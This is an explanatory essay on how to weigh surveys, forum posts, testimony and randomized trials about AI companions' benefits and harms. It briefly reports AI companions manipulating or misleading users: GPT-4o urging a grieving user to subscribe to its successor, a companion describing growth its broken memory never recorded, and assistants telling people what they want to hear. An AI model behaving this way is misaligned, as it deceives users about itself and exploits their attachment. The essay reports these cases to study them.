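*Observed odds of benefit to harm = (B ÷ H) × (b ÷ h) = true odds × ratio of speaking rates*

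In r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, the observed odds of benefit to harm were 25.4 to 3.0, or about 8.5 to 1. Equal rates of benefit and harm would produce the same result if people who benefited were about 8.5 times as likely to post about it as people who were harmed.

| How much likelier people who benefited are to post | True odds of benefit to harm |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 17 to 1 |
| Equally likely | 8.5 to 1 |
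| Twice as likely | 4.2 to 1 |
| 4 times as likely | 2.1 to 1 |
| 8.5 times as likely | 1 to 1 |
| 17 times as likely | 1 to 2 |

A ratio of 8.5 can build up from smaller differences because the filters multiply. If people who benefited are 1.7 times as likely as people who were hurt to get through each of four stages (joining, staying, posting and winning upvotes), the combined ratio is 1.7⁴, or about 8.4. Length of stay alone could produce a ratio that large. A happy member who posts once a month for a year writes 12 posts, while someone who has been hurt might write one and leave.

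People who feel wronged also have reasons to speak, so the true odds could be higher than 8.5 to 1. But *Me and My Bot* found only about 1.8 positive posts about the writer's own companion for every negative one. That study coded emotions rather than net effects, so the two ratios aren't strictly comparable. The gap still suggests that the choice of forum and posts strongly affected the 8.5 figure. The forum figures alone give little reason to think the true odds are 8 to 1 rather than 2 to 1.

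### The best and worst cases

A reader who knows nothing about the silent users can still calculate limits. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, apply this method to election polls. Suppose that a company invites all its users to take a survey, 10% respond, and 80% of those report a benefit. The respondents who benefited then make up 8% of all users. Of the 90% who stayed silent, perhaps nobody benefited, or perhaps everybody did:

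*Lowest possible share = 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%*

*Highest possible share = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 = 98%*

The distance between the limits always equals the share of people who did not respond. Here it would be 90 points whether 100 people answered or a million, while the usual margin of error would shrink almost to nothing as the sample grew. Dominitz and Manski cite a 2024 New York Times/Siena College poll with a response rate of about 1.4% and a stated margin of error of 2.8 points.

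According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried this method in 1953 and abandoned it because the limits were often too wide to be useful, and Manski later revived it. The method is more useful when a reader can defend an assumption about the silent users. For example, if between 30% and 80% of them benefited, the share among all users must be between 35% and 80%.

Knowing why people are silent can also narrow the limits, as *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) shows with data on HIV in Malawi. Some people had no test result because they had moved away, and the researchers assumed that moving was unrelated to HIV status. Suppose a technical fault kept the company's invitation from a random 60% of users, so that only 30% saw and ignored it. The limits would then narrow to 20% and 95%.

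Researchers can also run the calculation backward to find how different the silent users would have to be from those who responded to overturn a finding. In the company's survey, the claim that most users benefit fails if fewer than 47% of the silent users benefited. That could easily be true, so the claim is weakly supported.

The forum result is even more fragile. About 380 posts described a net benefit and 45 a net harm. Assuming each post came from a different person, the two groups would be equal in size if about 340 more of the silent members had been harmed than helped. That is just over 1% of the forum's members.

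### False links between traits

If two traits both affect who enters a sample, they can be linked in the sample even though they are unrelated in the population. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that it can make associations within a sample misleading. Researchers sometimes trust these associations even when they concede that their sample can't show how common something is.

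In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Gibran Hemani and colleagues use the example of a school that selects children for academic or sporting ability. Pupils who are bad at sport must have got in for their academic ability, so the two talents will seem to exclude each other at the school, even if they are unrelated among children in general.

Loneliness and heavy use of an AI companion could be linked in the same way. Suppose that half of 1,000 users are lonely and half are heavy users, with no connection between the two. Each of the four groups then has 250 people, so half of the heavy users and half of the light users are lonely. The table shows what a researcher would find among those who post.

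| Who posts | Neither trait | Lonely only | Heavy use only | Both | Heavy users who seem lonely | Light users who seem lonely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either trait is reason enough | 4% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 83% |
| Each trait doubles the chance | 4% | 8% | 8% | 16% | 67% | 67% |
| Mainly people with both traits | 4% | 4% | 4% | 40% | 91% | 50% |

In the top row, 100 heavy users post, of whom 50 are lonely, and 60 light users post, of whom 50 are lonely, so heavy use seems to protect people from loneliness. In the bottom row, heavy use seems to go with loneliness, and in the middle row the two appear unrelated, as they really are. A general forum for companion users may resemble the top row, since people could join because they are lonely or because they use the app constantly. A group for people whose chatbot use has gone wrong may be closer to the bottom row. Researchers rarely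 know the posting rates, so they can't assume that the bias runs in a particular direction.

Hemani and colleagues describe a real case in which an association depended on the sample. Among volunteers who logged symptoms in a COVID-19 app, people taking a common type of blood pressure drug were twice as likely to report the disease. Among only the volunteers who had been tested, the association reversed. They also built a web tool that calculates how strong selection would have to be to produce a given association by itself. Anyone who finds a link between loneliness and heavy AI use in forum data could run the same check.

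### Remedies and their limits

The best remedy is to invite people at random from the whole population, so that their enthusiasm doesn't affect whether researchers approach them, though it can still affect whether they answer. Response rates to telephone polls like Pew's fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2016, according to figures Dominitz and Manski cite. Random samples also contain few companion users. Pew's February 2026 survey probably included only about 200 people who used AI for companionship, too few to reveal much about rare harms.

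Having a huge number of volunteers does not make a survey representative. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) describes a survey of Facebook users that received about 250,000 responses a week and still overestimated the share of American adults vaccinated against COVID-19 by 17 percentage points.

Researchers can address the second filter by following people who quit. The second survey in *Living with AI Companions* included people who had stopped using chatbots, but 63% of the original participants did not respond to it. For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), researchers followed 114 of 149 participants for a year and compared them with the 35 who dropped out. The two groups had started with similar motives and dependence on AI, which is reassuring, but the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so they could not compare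 the groups on the main outcome.

Recruiting outside companion communities reaches people who would never post in them. The 2025 *Rise of AI Companions* recruited 1,131 Character.AI users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three chatbots, which excluded people who gave up quickly and anyone devoted to a single companion. Only 237 participants shared their chats, so the researchers adjusted the results using a statistical model of who shares chats. This adjustment can help, but it depends on assumptions about why the others declined.

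Reweighting gives more influence to groups that a sample underrepresents. If young men make up 10% of respondents but 20% of users, each young man's answer counts double. This corrects for age and sex, but if happy young men are more likely to respond than unhappy ones, the result is still biased. Dominitz and Manski note that weighting can even make the bias worse. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccination in India. The larger one, which typically had 25,000 responses, was off by an average of 37% even after weighting, while a better-designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14%.

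### What a biased sample can still establish

One genuine account shows that an experience is possible, however the researcher found it, and a biased sample can still show a range of experiences. Shen and colleagues identified three patterns of reported addiction: becoming absorbed in roleplay (125 cases), becoming attached to a companion (86), and getting caught up in the pursuit of knowledge (13). Those counts are poor evidence of which pattern is most common among users, but a developer who had worried only about romance would learn that roleplay can be a problem too.

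Reports can also establish a minimum number of cases even when many people stay silent, if the reports are genuine and concern different people. Morrin and colleagues' raters found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, although they agreed only moderately about which reports qualified. Even an accurate minimum may be far below the true number. According to NPR, OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of mania or psychosis. Morrin and colleagues put the number of weekly users at 900 million, so 0.07% would be roughly 630,000 people, some of whom would have had symptoms without a chatbot.

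## Allowing for reasons to misreport

Even a sample that left nobody out would mislead readers if the people in it slanted their accounts. Motivated reporting means slanting an account, knowingly or not, toward what the speaker has reason to want others to believe. Users of AI companions often have such reasons, and so do researchers, writers, people suing over the companions, and the companies that sell them.

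### Lies, impressions, self-deception and mistakes

Suppose a woman tells her sister that she talks to her AI companion for an hour a day, but the chat logs record four hours. The logs show that she is wrong, but not why. She may know the real figure and be lying. She may be managing the impression she makes, for example by mentioning only the hour after dinner. She may have deceived herself, or she may have guessed badly.

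People can manage impressions without saying anything false. One interviewee in *Large Language Lovers* told their adult children about using AI for business but left out the romance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* quotes a dictionary that defines a lie as a false statement made with the intention to deceive. If the part about business was true, as it may well have been, the interviewee didn't lie by that definition, but the children would still have been misled about how their parent used AI.

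The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes self-deception as holding a false belief, despite evidence against it, because of a motive or emotion. In its example, Allison misreads the signs of her daughter's learning difficulties because she doesn't want her daughter to have them. Philosophers disagree about whether people like Allison intend to deceive themselves. Some self-deceivers behave as if they partly know the truth. The woman with the companion might do this by switching off her phone's weekly screen-time report.

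| Kind of misreport | What the speaker believes | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The statement is false | A private note or message that gives the real figure |
| Impression management | Often that the statement is true, though incomplete | The account changes with the audience |
| Self-deception | The statement is true, despite evidence the speaker has seen | The account stays the same in private, and the speaker avoids or explains away the evidence |
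| Honest error | The statement is true | The speaker has no stake in the answer and corrects it when shown the logs |

The test of changing the audience comes from personality research. Psychologists measure the tendency to give flattering answers with questionnaires called social desirability scales. *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* compares people's scores when they answered anonymously and publicly. Scores on the scales most closely tied to impression management rose the most in public. Self-deception should change less, because the speaker is part of the audience either way.

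Anonymity may not remove impression management completely. In *Socially Desirable Responding and Sexuality Self-Reports*, Meston, Heiman and colleagues (1998) gave anonymous questionnaires to 504 people. Those who scored higher on impression management reported less sexual drive and experience. They may have been shading their answers despite being anonymous, or they may really have led more conventional lives. The study can't tell which, and a questionnaire about AI romance would have the same problem.

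Researchers sometimes get around embarrassment by asking people about their peers. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* describes a survey in which about 60% of students said they used AI, but estimated that about 90% of their peers did. The researchers attribute the gap to shame, but KQED points out that the students may also have overestimated how much their peers use AI. Undergraduates asked to explain the gap mostly mentioned shame, but people often misjudge the causes of behavior. The method would probably work even less well for AI romance. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said the worst part was not being able to tell anyone, and people can't report on relationships their friends hide from them.

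### Who has a reason to shade an account

Users with AI partners often have to defend them. Another participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* read comments claiming that people turn to AI because nobody loves them, and started to wonder whether the relationship was okay. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, a therapist who used a companion reported that their own support group had called them "double-crazy". Someone who expects this treatment may overstate the benefits and keep quiet about the bad experiences. But in front of a disapproving parent or doctor, the same person may sound more ashamed of the relationship than they are.

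Users who have spent a lot of money and time on a companion have another reason to defend it. Ayrin was spending 56 hours a week and $200 a month on Leo, so it would have been hard for her to conclude that the money and time were wasted. People who have left a companion may be tempted to exaggerate the harm instead, since they can account for a lost year more easily by blaming a manipulative app than by admitting they enjoyed it.

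People who sue have to show that they were harmed and that the product caused it, so they have a financial reason to emphasize both. Their accounts still have value as evidence, because the company's lawyers will question them and can usually obtain the chat logs. Advocates have interests too. In January 2025, the Tech Justice Law Project (TJLP, 2025) and two other groups complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about Replika's advertising. TJLP was also suing Character.AI and wanted to make a broader case against companion apps.

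According to that complaint, also covered in *AI App Replika Accused of Deceptive Marketing* (Chow, 2025), Replika's advertisements misstated scientific research and used testimonials from users who didn't exist. If this is true, some published praise of Replika isn't first-person evidence. Motives matter most when nobody else can check a claim. TJLP's motive matters fairly little here, because anyone can compare an advertisement with the study it cites.

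A company's interests also change with its products. A firm selling a companion has reason to describe users' attachment as healing, while a firm replacing a popular model has reason to describe attachment to the old one as unhealthy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that when OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" relative to GPT-4o as an improvement. The statement could be accurate, but OpenAI had an interest in making it whether or not it was, so readers should ask how the company measured reliance.

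Interviewees may try to please the interviewer. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see their own dependence on AI, used an anonymous online questionnaire for this reason. Participants didn't have to face an interviewer, but they could still guess what researchers studying dependence hoped to find.

Journalists need stories that people will read, so they tend to choose the unusual couple over the user who got bored. They also need numbers. Tait reports that 67% of online daters worldwide are open to dating a chatbot, a figure from a report on romance scams by Norton, which sells security software.

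Researchers also have opinions. *My Boyfriend is AI* is unusually candid in stating that it seeks to destigmatize AI companionship. Its overview mistakenly treats silence about harm as a report of no harm, which happens to suit this aim. The mistake may have been careless, and researchers who set out to expose manipulative design can also make mistakes that suit their aims. Readers can use a declared aim to decide which numbers to check first.

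### Would they have said it anyway?

People have so many motives to misreport that a reader could find a reason to doubt anybody. It is more useful to estimate how likely the speaker would have been to make the statement if it were false, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, than to look for motives. If the speaker would almost certainly have made it anyway, the statement should hardly change the reader's mind, even if it happens to be true.

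A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who has spent months defending her AI partner might write that she has tried three times to cut back and failed, and that she now hides the chats at work. She would have little reason to write this if it were false, because it embarrasses her and gives critics of AI companions an argument. Courts reason similarly when they admit some hearsay because it damaged the interests of the person who said it.

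During a campaign to stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o, a user might post that the model saved them from depression. They may be sincere. But someone the model had only cheered up would also have a strong reason to write something like this, because it could help keep the model available.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a reader starts out giving each claim a 20% chance of being true:

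| Statement | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is true, after the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted user admits failing to cut back | 20% | 2% | 10 | 71% |
| Campaigner credits the model with ending a depression | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |

The admission is stronger evidence even though most dependent users would never make it. What matters is that hardly anyone else would.

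Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest depends on the audience. On a forum for people in love, "I can't live without him" may be a compliment, and people campaigning to keep a model use their dependence on it as an argument. The member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI who compared losing a companion to the death of a good friend also wrote "I need him", and in the same post denied that the relationship was unhealthy. The member was pleading on the companion's behalf, so a reader can't treat "I need him" as a reluctant confession. The participants in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* who continued relationships in which they identified harms are more convincing, because their criticism raises the awkward question of why they stay.

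The test applies to one claim at a time. A campaigner's post is excellent evidence that they want the model back, since few people would campaign for something they didn't want. It is decent evidence that they used the model a lot, but much weaker evidence of what the model did for their health. A reader could learn more about the health claim from what the same account posted before anyone knew the model was going away. If the user had already credited GPT-4o six months earlier with lifting their depression, the campaign can't have been their motive for saying so then.

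Collecting more campaign posts doesn't remove people's reasons to misreport. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* analyzes 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each. About 59% of the posts fitted none of the study's ten codes for what users valued or objected to. The study also warns that people write such posts for an audience and may amplify their grief. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag over eight months. A collection that large gives a good picture of campaigners' reasons and demands, but it includes only people who chose to use the hashtag.

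Sometimes researchers can test the claim itself. Many campaigners called GPT-4o's successors cold and soulless. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) measured whether the newer models had less empathy and found that they did not. This doesn't mean that the campaigners were lying. They may have noticed a real change in style and mistaken it for a loss of empathy.

### When the AI has a hand in the account

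A user may draft a post praising an AI companion with that companion's help, or ask it what to publish. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* describes a woman who cried with guilt after sharing intimate conversations online without asking her AI partner. The AI replied that updates that might inspire others were fine, but some things were sacred and should stay private. It offered to go through her posts with her and decide what to delete. A researcher who collected the posts afterward could be reading a record the companion had helped edit.

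A chatbot can also influence what the user does and how she explains it. Sixth Tone describes a Chinese user who held a funeral for her digital husband when OpenAI retired GPT-4o. She had meant to cancel her subscription, but GPT-4o asked her to think of the new model as their child, and she subscribed to GPT-5.2. The company's own product had supplied her explanation for continuing to pay. OpenAI need not have planned this, because a model playing a devoted husband could easily produce such a line.

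Journalists have also used AI companions as sources about their users. Tait interviewed Vera's companion, Teddy, by sending Vera questions, which she pasted into the chat. According to Teddy's answers, Vera's self-esteem had improved in their seven months together, and she used to think of herself as a waste of space. Tait used the same method to interview Lani, the AI girlfriend of Rob, a software engineer who had written the platform Lani runs on. According to Lani's answers, Rob had become better at accepting praise.

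These answers add almost nothing to what Vera and Rob could have said themselves, though they look like a second opinion from someone close to the user. Teddy's information about Vera comes from what she types, and she customized him to be devoted. A model in that role would probably describe her as braver and happier whether or not she was. The old chats would be better evidence, because a researcher could use them to check whether Vera called herself a waste of space in November and had stopped by spring.

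According to Wu, OpenAI also had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5. Such a text shows what the model produces when asked for a eulogy.

Statements about the relationship need checking against the software because they often describe things the user can't see. When a companion tells someone "I know you" or "talking with you has changed me", it implies that something has accumulated in the system. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) checked whether it had. They built a companion called Lita and put it on the workplace chat of nine colleagues for about a month. Lita stored facts about each user, observations about their habits, and first-person notes about how it was changing. They then compared Lita's description of itself, the users' ratings, and the system's code and logs.

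The store of facts worked, and Lita kept all 253. The other two stores had never worked as designed. A new entry was supposed to strengthen any similar existing entry, which the software tried to find by splitting the text at spaces and looking for at least three words in common. But the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the software treated each entry as one long word and never found a match. As it saved new observations about users, it discarded old ones, 296 of 402 by the end. The heaviest user lost the most, with 12 of 61 observations surviving, compared with 10 of 15 for the lightest.

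Lita's users couldn't have known this. On average, they rated its memory of past conversations at 67% of the way up the scale and its understanding of their interests at 50%, although only the memory of past conversations had a working store behind it. They were more skeptical about the relationship. One of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations. The researchers had approved that statement for the questionnaire four months before they discovered that the mechanism for this growth had never run.

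Nine colleagues of the researchers can't show how people in love would judge such claims, and six of them regarded Lita as someone they didn't really know yet. The questionnaire was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match anyone's ratings to their logs. But one system is enough to show that a companion can fluently describe growth that its memory couldn't record. Ikeda and Ishikawa count Lita's recall as supported, but leave open whether it understood its users in some other way, since it still drew on the observations that survived. Only someone with the code and the logs, usually the developer, can run this kind of check.

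*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) objects to discounting what an AI reports about its inner states merely because it is an AI. The reasons for doubting Teddy and Lita are more specific, and would apply equally to a human witness in the same position. Vera customized Teddy, and the researchers wrote Lita's personality. Both companions depend on their users for information, and assistants trained on human feedback tend to tell people what they want to hear.

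### The risk of disbelieving people unfairly

Readers who look hard for motives to misreport can dismiss people who are telling the truth. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls one form of this testimonial injustice, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. *Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) takes an example from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé, Dickie, but Dickie's father silences her by contrasting female intuition with facts. He wrongs Marge and misses the chance to learn who killed his son.

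Fricker allows hearers to doubt some speakers. She accepts that they have to rely on generalizations about speakers to judge credibility quickly, and that this can be entirely proper. Hearers do a speaker an injustice when they rely on a prejudiced generalization. Prejudice can also give a speaker too much credibility, which might happen when readers trust a psychologist's guess about AI romance over the account of someone in such a relationship.

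Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, apply Fricker's idea to people who have close relationships with AI. They argue that companies, regulators and clinicians presume these users are confused and so treat what they say as a symptom. If a user objects, that seems to confirm the diagnosis. When users protested at the loss of GPT-4o, for instance, critics took their grief as proof of dangerous dependency. Bye and Kuhlmann say this treatment is hardest on neurodivergent people and others whose judgment institutions already distrust.

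The argument is persuasive about what a relationship is like and what its loss means, because the user is the best available witness to both, but it is much less persuasive about causes and average effects. Doubting a user's belief that a companion cured their depression is not insulting, because anyone could be wrong about that. Bye and Kuhlmann themselves accept that companion products have seriously harmed some people and that companies have a duty of care.

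Stigma can also make forum posts more honest than survey answers. *My Boyfriend is AI* argues that people probably speak more candidly under pseudonyms than in surveys, where they may fear judgment. This is plausible for something like being in love with a chatbot, which many people would hide from a pollster. But forum posts still have an audience. Participants in *Large Language Lovers* increasingly preferred private groups because they feared harassment on public ones. Regular members also have reputations under their usernames and friends on the forum they could lose. An anonymous questionnaire may therefore be better than a forum for learning about people's doubts, even if the forum is better for learning about their love.

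Discounting a person's account is justified when the reason comes from the statement and the circumstances in which the person made it, but the person's love for a chatbot isn't reason enough. The reader should be able to name the motive for misreporting, discount only the claims that motive affects, and apply the same discount to the other side. For example, a reader who discounts a campaigner's account of recovering because the campaigner wants a model back should also discount a plaintiff's account of being ruined, since the plaintiff wants damages.

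Bye and Kuhlmann draw a comparison with medicine. Most patients who take a potentially addictive drug don't become dependent on it, so doctors look for risk factors in each patient rather than presume that everyone who takes it is compromised. The same approach works for testimony about AI. A reader has good reason to doubt a man who insists that he is fine if his chat logs show him planning to quit his job because a chatbot has convinced him that he is a prophet. Knowing only that a man says goodnight to an AI girlfriend doesn't give the reader such a reason.

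## Comparing reports of attachment with controlled studies

Even an honest user can't know how lonely she would be if she had never downloaded the app. Researchers can estimate this for a group of people by randomly assigning who talks to a chatbot, or which kind of chatbot they get. Several teams have done so, mostly with ordinary adults and students over two to four weeks. On average, participants gained less than enthusiastic users describe and suffered much less than the worst accounts suggest.

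### What each trial compared

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest trial, between April and June 2025. To vary how strongly a model seeks a relationship with its user, they added a steering vector to Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity while it writes, and changing its strength made the model warmer or colder. At the warm end, the model joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user. At the cold end, it was formal and distant. When simulated users asked the model to behave like a close friend or more like a tool, its style hardly changed, whereas models that had only a written instruction about their personality changed a great deal.

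Of the 2,028 UK adults who joined, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the study. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five warmth settings, a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

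Three smaller trials addressed different questions. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton compared using Replika with playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied whether people typed to ChatGPT or spoke with it, and what they talked about. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared a chatbot with a fellow student.

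| Trial | Participants | What chance decided | Approximate contact with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 adults, four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | 2 to 3.5 hours |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text or one of two voices, and topic | 2.5 hours |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, three weeks | Replika or word games | At least 3 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, two weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or journal | 8 to 10 messages a day |

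In the two largest trials, everybody talked to an AI, so neither can show whether people would have been better off without one.

### Better moods, but not less loneliness

Li's trial comes closest to testing the claim that an AI companion cures loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) says that the researchers recruited students in their first semester, when many people feel cut off. Every day for two weeks, each student texted another first-year student, texted a chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam to act like a caring friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner and by about 2% in both the Sam and journal groups.

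Without the journal group for comparison, the 2% fall among Sam's users would have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot. Some of those users could have sincerely and correctly told an interviewer that they had become less lonely since they started talking to Sam, even though the chatbot probably didn't cause the change.

Students did report less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students offered much less in return. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can look after someone else. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, and the human partners had other advantages. Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs had met briefly in the lab, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group.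 By the end, a third of the students with human partners had exchanged contact details.

Earlier experiments seem to contradict Li's result. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Loneliness also fell over a week of use. Timing probably explains much of the disagreement. A question asked right after a conversation mostly measures relief, whereas Li and colleagues measured loneliness before the study and again on day 15. People in De Freitas's experiments also underestimated how much the companion would help, so users don't always exaggerate the benefits.

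Kirk and colleagues also found short-lived relief. After a conversation, people who had talked to warmer models felt about 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale than people who had talked to colder ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (mostly depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and social ties).

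That result is fairly precise. For emotional health, the data were consistent with an average difference between warm and cold models of at most 0.05 standard deviations in either direction, which few people would notice in themselves. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another, and in a typical population about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. But this result compares two kinds of AI. To estimate the effect of a month of AI use, Kirk and colleagues had to compare people in the main trial with people who had only one session, and people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

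People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Yet they were no worse off than people who had used the model once, while the policy debaters seemed to be better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who have emotional conversations miss a benefit rather than suffer direct harm. If so, a user could be right that her nightly talks did her no harm, and still have been better off debating policy.

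Guingrich and Graziano found no difference in loneliness or social health between people who used Replika and people who played word games. Their trial was much less precise because only 155 people finished it. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit or harm, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

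Replika users did want company more than the word-game players after one and two weeks. On a five-point scale, the averages after a week were 1.95 and 1.46, and the difference had disappeared by day 21. This could mean that the chatbot left people wanting real conversation or that it encouraged them to seek it. People who say that an AI companion pushed them toward friends and people who say that it left them empty could both cite this result.

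### Liking an AI less and wanting it more

Some users describe going back to an AI companion they no longer enjoy. Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler, for example, can crave a game that has stopped being fun.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a gap between liking and wanting. They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the model was. They measured wanting as separation distress, asking participants each week to rate how sad they were that their conversations had finished.

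In the first session, participants rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the 20th session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warmer models had fallen a little, but about half of the change came from higher ratings of the colder ones. First impressions of a warm companion are therefore a poor guide to how people will later compare it with a colder one, which matters to developers who train models on such impressions.

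Separation distress rose instead, by about 2 points a week across all settings and slightly faster with warm models. On average, it was about 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. Meanwhile, participants felt less and less understood by the model. People who had used warm models for a month were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a single session had no such effect.

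The rise in distress came mainly from the last week. Until then, participants who felt sad on a Friday knew that the model would be back on Monday. In the final week, they were about to lose it altogether, so they were answering the same question about a permanent loss instead of a weekend break. The data are therefore better evidence that people mind losing an AI than that a bond had been deepening steadily for a month. They fit the accounts of users who grieved when a company changed or closed a product, though the sadness in the trial was presumably much milder.

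Kirk and colleagues then sorted individuals by whether their liking and their wanting had gone up or down. For 45% of them, both rose, and for 18%, both fell. Another 14% came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. To express how much warm models added to this last group, they used a figure from epidemiology:

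*Number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected with warm models − share affected with cold models)*

For every 23 people given a warm model rather than a cold one, one more person fell into the group. For people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one, it was one more in every 11.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. A number needed to harm of 23 is a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, it implies that roughly 25% of people with warm models came to like the chatbot less and want it more, compared with 21% even of those whose chatbot was formal and distant. The researchers classified people by the direction of their trends, so a slight fall in liking and a slight rise in sadness were enough. Few of these people can have resembled the woman who skipped classes to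 talk to her companion. The trial supports the claim that warmth makes this pattern somewhat more common, but it doesn't show that one user in 23 becomes addicted.

These measures all relied on what people said, so Kirk and colleagues also tested what they did. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the AI and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time and earned nothing, but 44% still chose to do it. They had rated their separation distress at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 36 for those who left. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on testimony, because people's reports of distress matched their behavior.

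The test gives less support to the idea that warm models cause more attachment. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm model, but people with the coldest one also said goodbye often, and the overall difference between warm and cold models was not statistically significant. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt more negative toward it afterward, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Some goodbyes must have been politeness, since many people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. The odds of a goodbye were half as high after a single session as at the end of the month, which would correspond to a rate of about 28%, so more than half of the goodbyes at the end of the month might have happened without a month of contact.

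Separation distress, engagement and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting, and the warmest setting put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the setting at which attachment peaked.

### What users credit for the bond

Users often say that a companion's memory makes the relationship possible. Kirk and colleagues could test this because they randomly assigned participants to models with or without memory. Participants noticed the difference, rating the model's memory of past conversations at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. But memory made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the model, and little difference to most other outcomes. It moved people about 3 points toward seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool, whereas warmth moved them more than 14 points.

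Among people whose model had no memory, those with warm versions also rated its memory 13 points higher than the others did. Some users may therefore think memory caused an effect that came from warmth, much as students in Nisbett and Wilson's study thought they disliked a teacher because of his accent, when the cause was his coldness.

This doesn't refute Ayrin's account of her resets. The models had little worth remembering after four weeks of short conversations, and losing a shared history is different from never having one. To test her claim, researchers would have to erase the memory of companions that people had already grown attached to, which would be hard to justify.

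People can also be wrong about how much a chatbot has affected them. Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they saw Replika as having feelings, consciousness and other human traits, and whether it had helped or harmed their relationships. Those who humanized it more reported more positive effects on their social lives, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But when the same people filled in a separate questionnaire about their friendships, family ties and sense of belonging, those who had humanized Replika more scored no better or worse than the others.

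The word-game players' answers make the reported effects look even less reliable. Players who attributed a mind to the games, perhaps because the games felt like an opponent, also tended to report that playing had affected their relationships, though this correlation was weaker, at 0.33. Wordle is unlikely to have affected many players' family relationships, so some people may choose high numbers on both kinds of question, or assume that anything they find vivid must have influenced them.

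The improvements that users reported could still be real. The questionnaire asked about social life in general, so it could have missed a specific change, such as an improvement in how someone talks to a difficult parent. And with 78 people in the chatbot group, the researchers could have missed a weak relationship between humanizing Replika and social health. Still, the finding is a good reason to prefer specific accounts to general ratings. If a user who thinks of her companion as a person says that it improved her marriage, a description of what she and her husband now do differently is more informative than her estimate of how large the improvement was.

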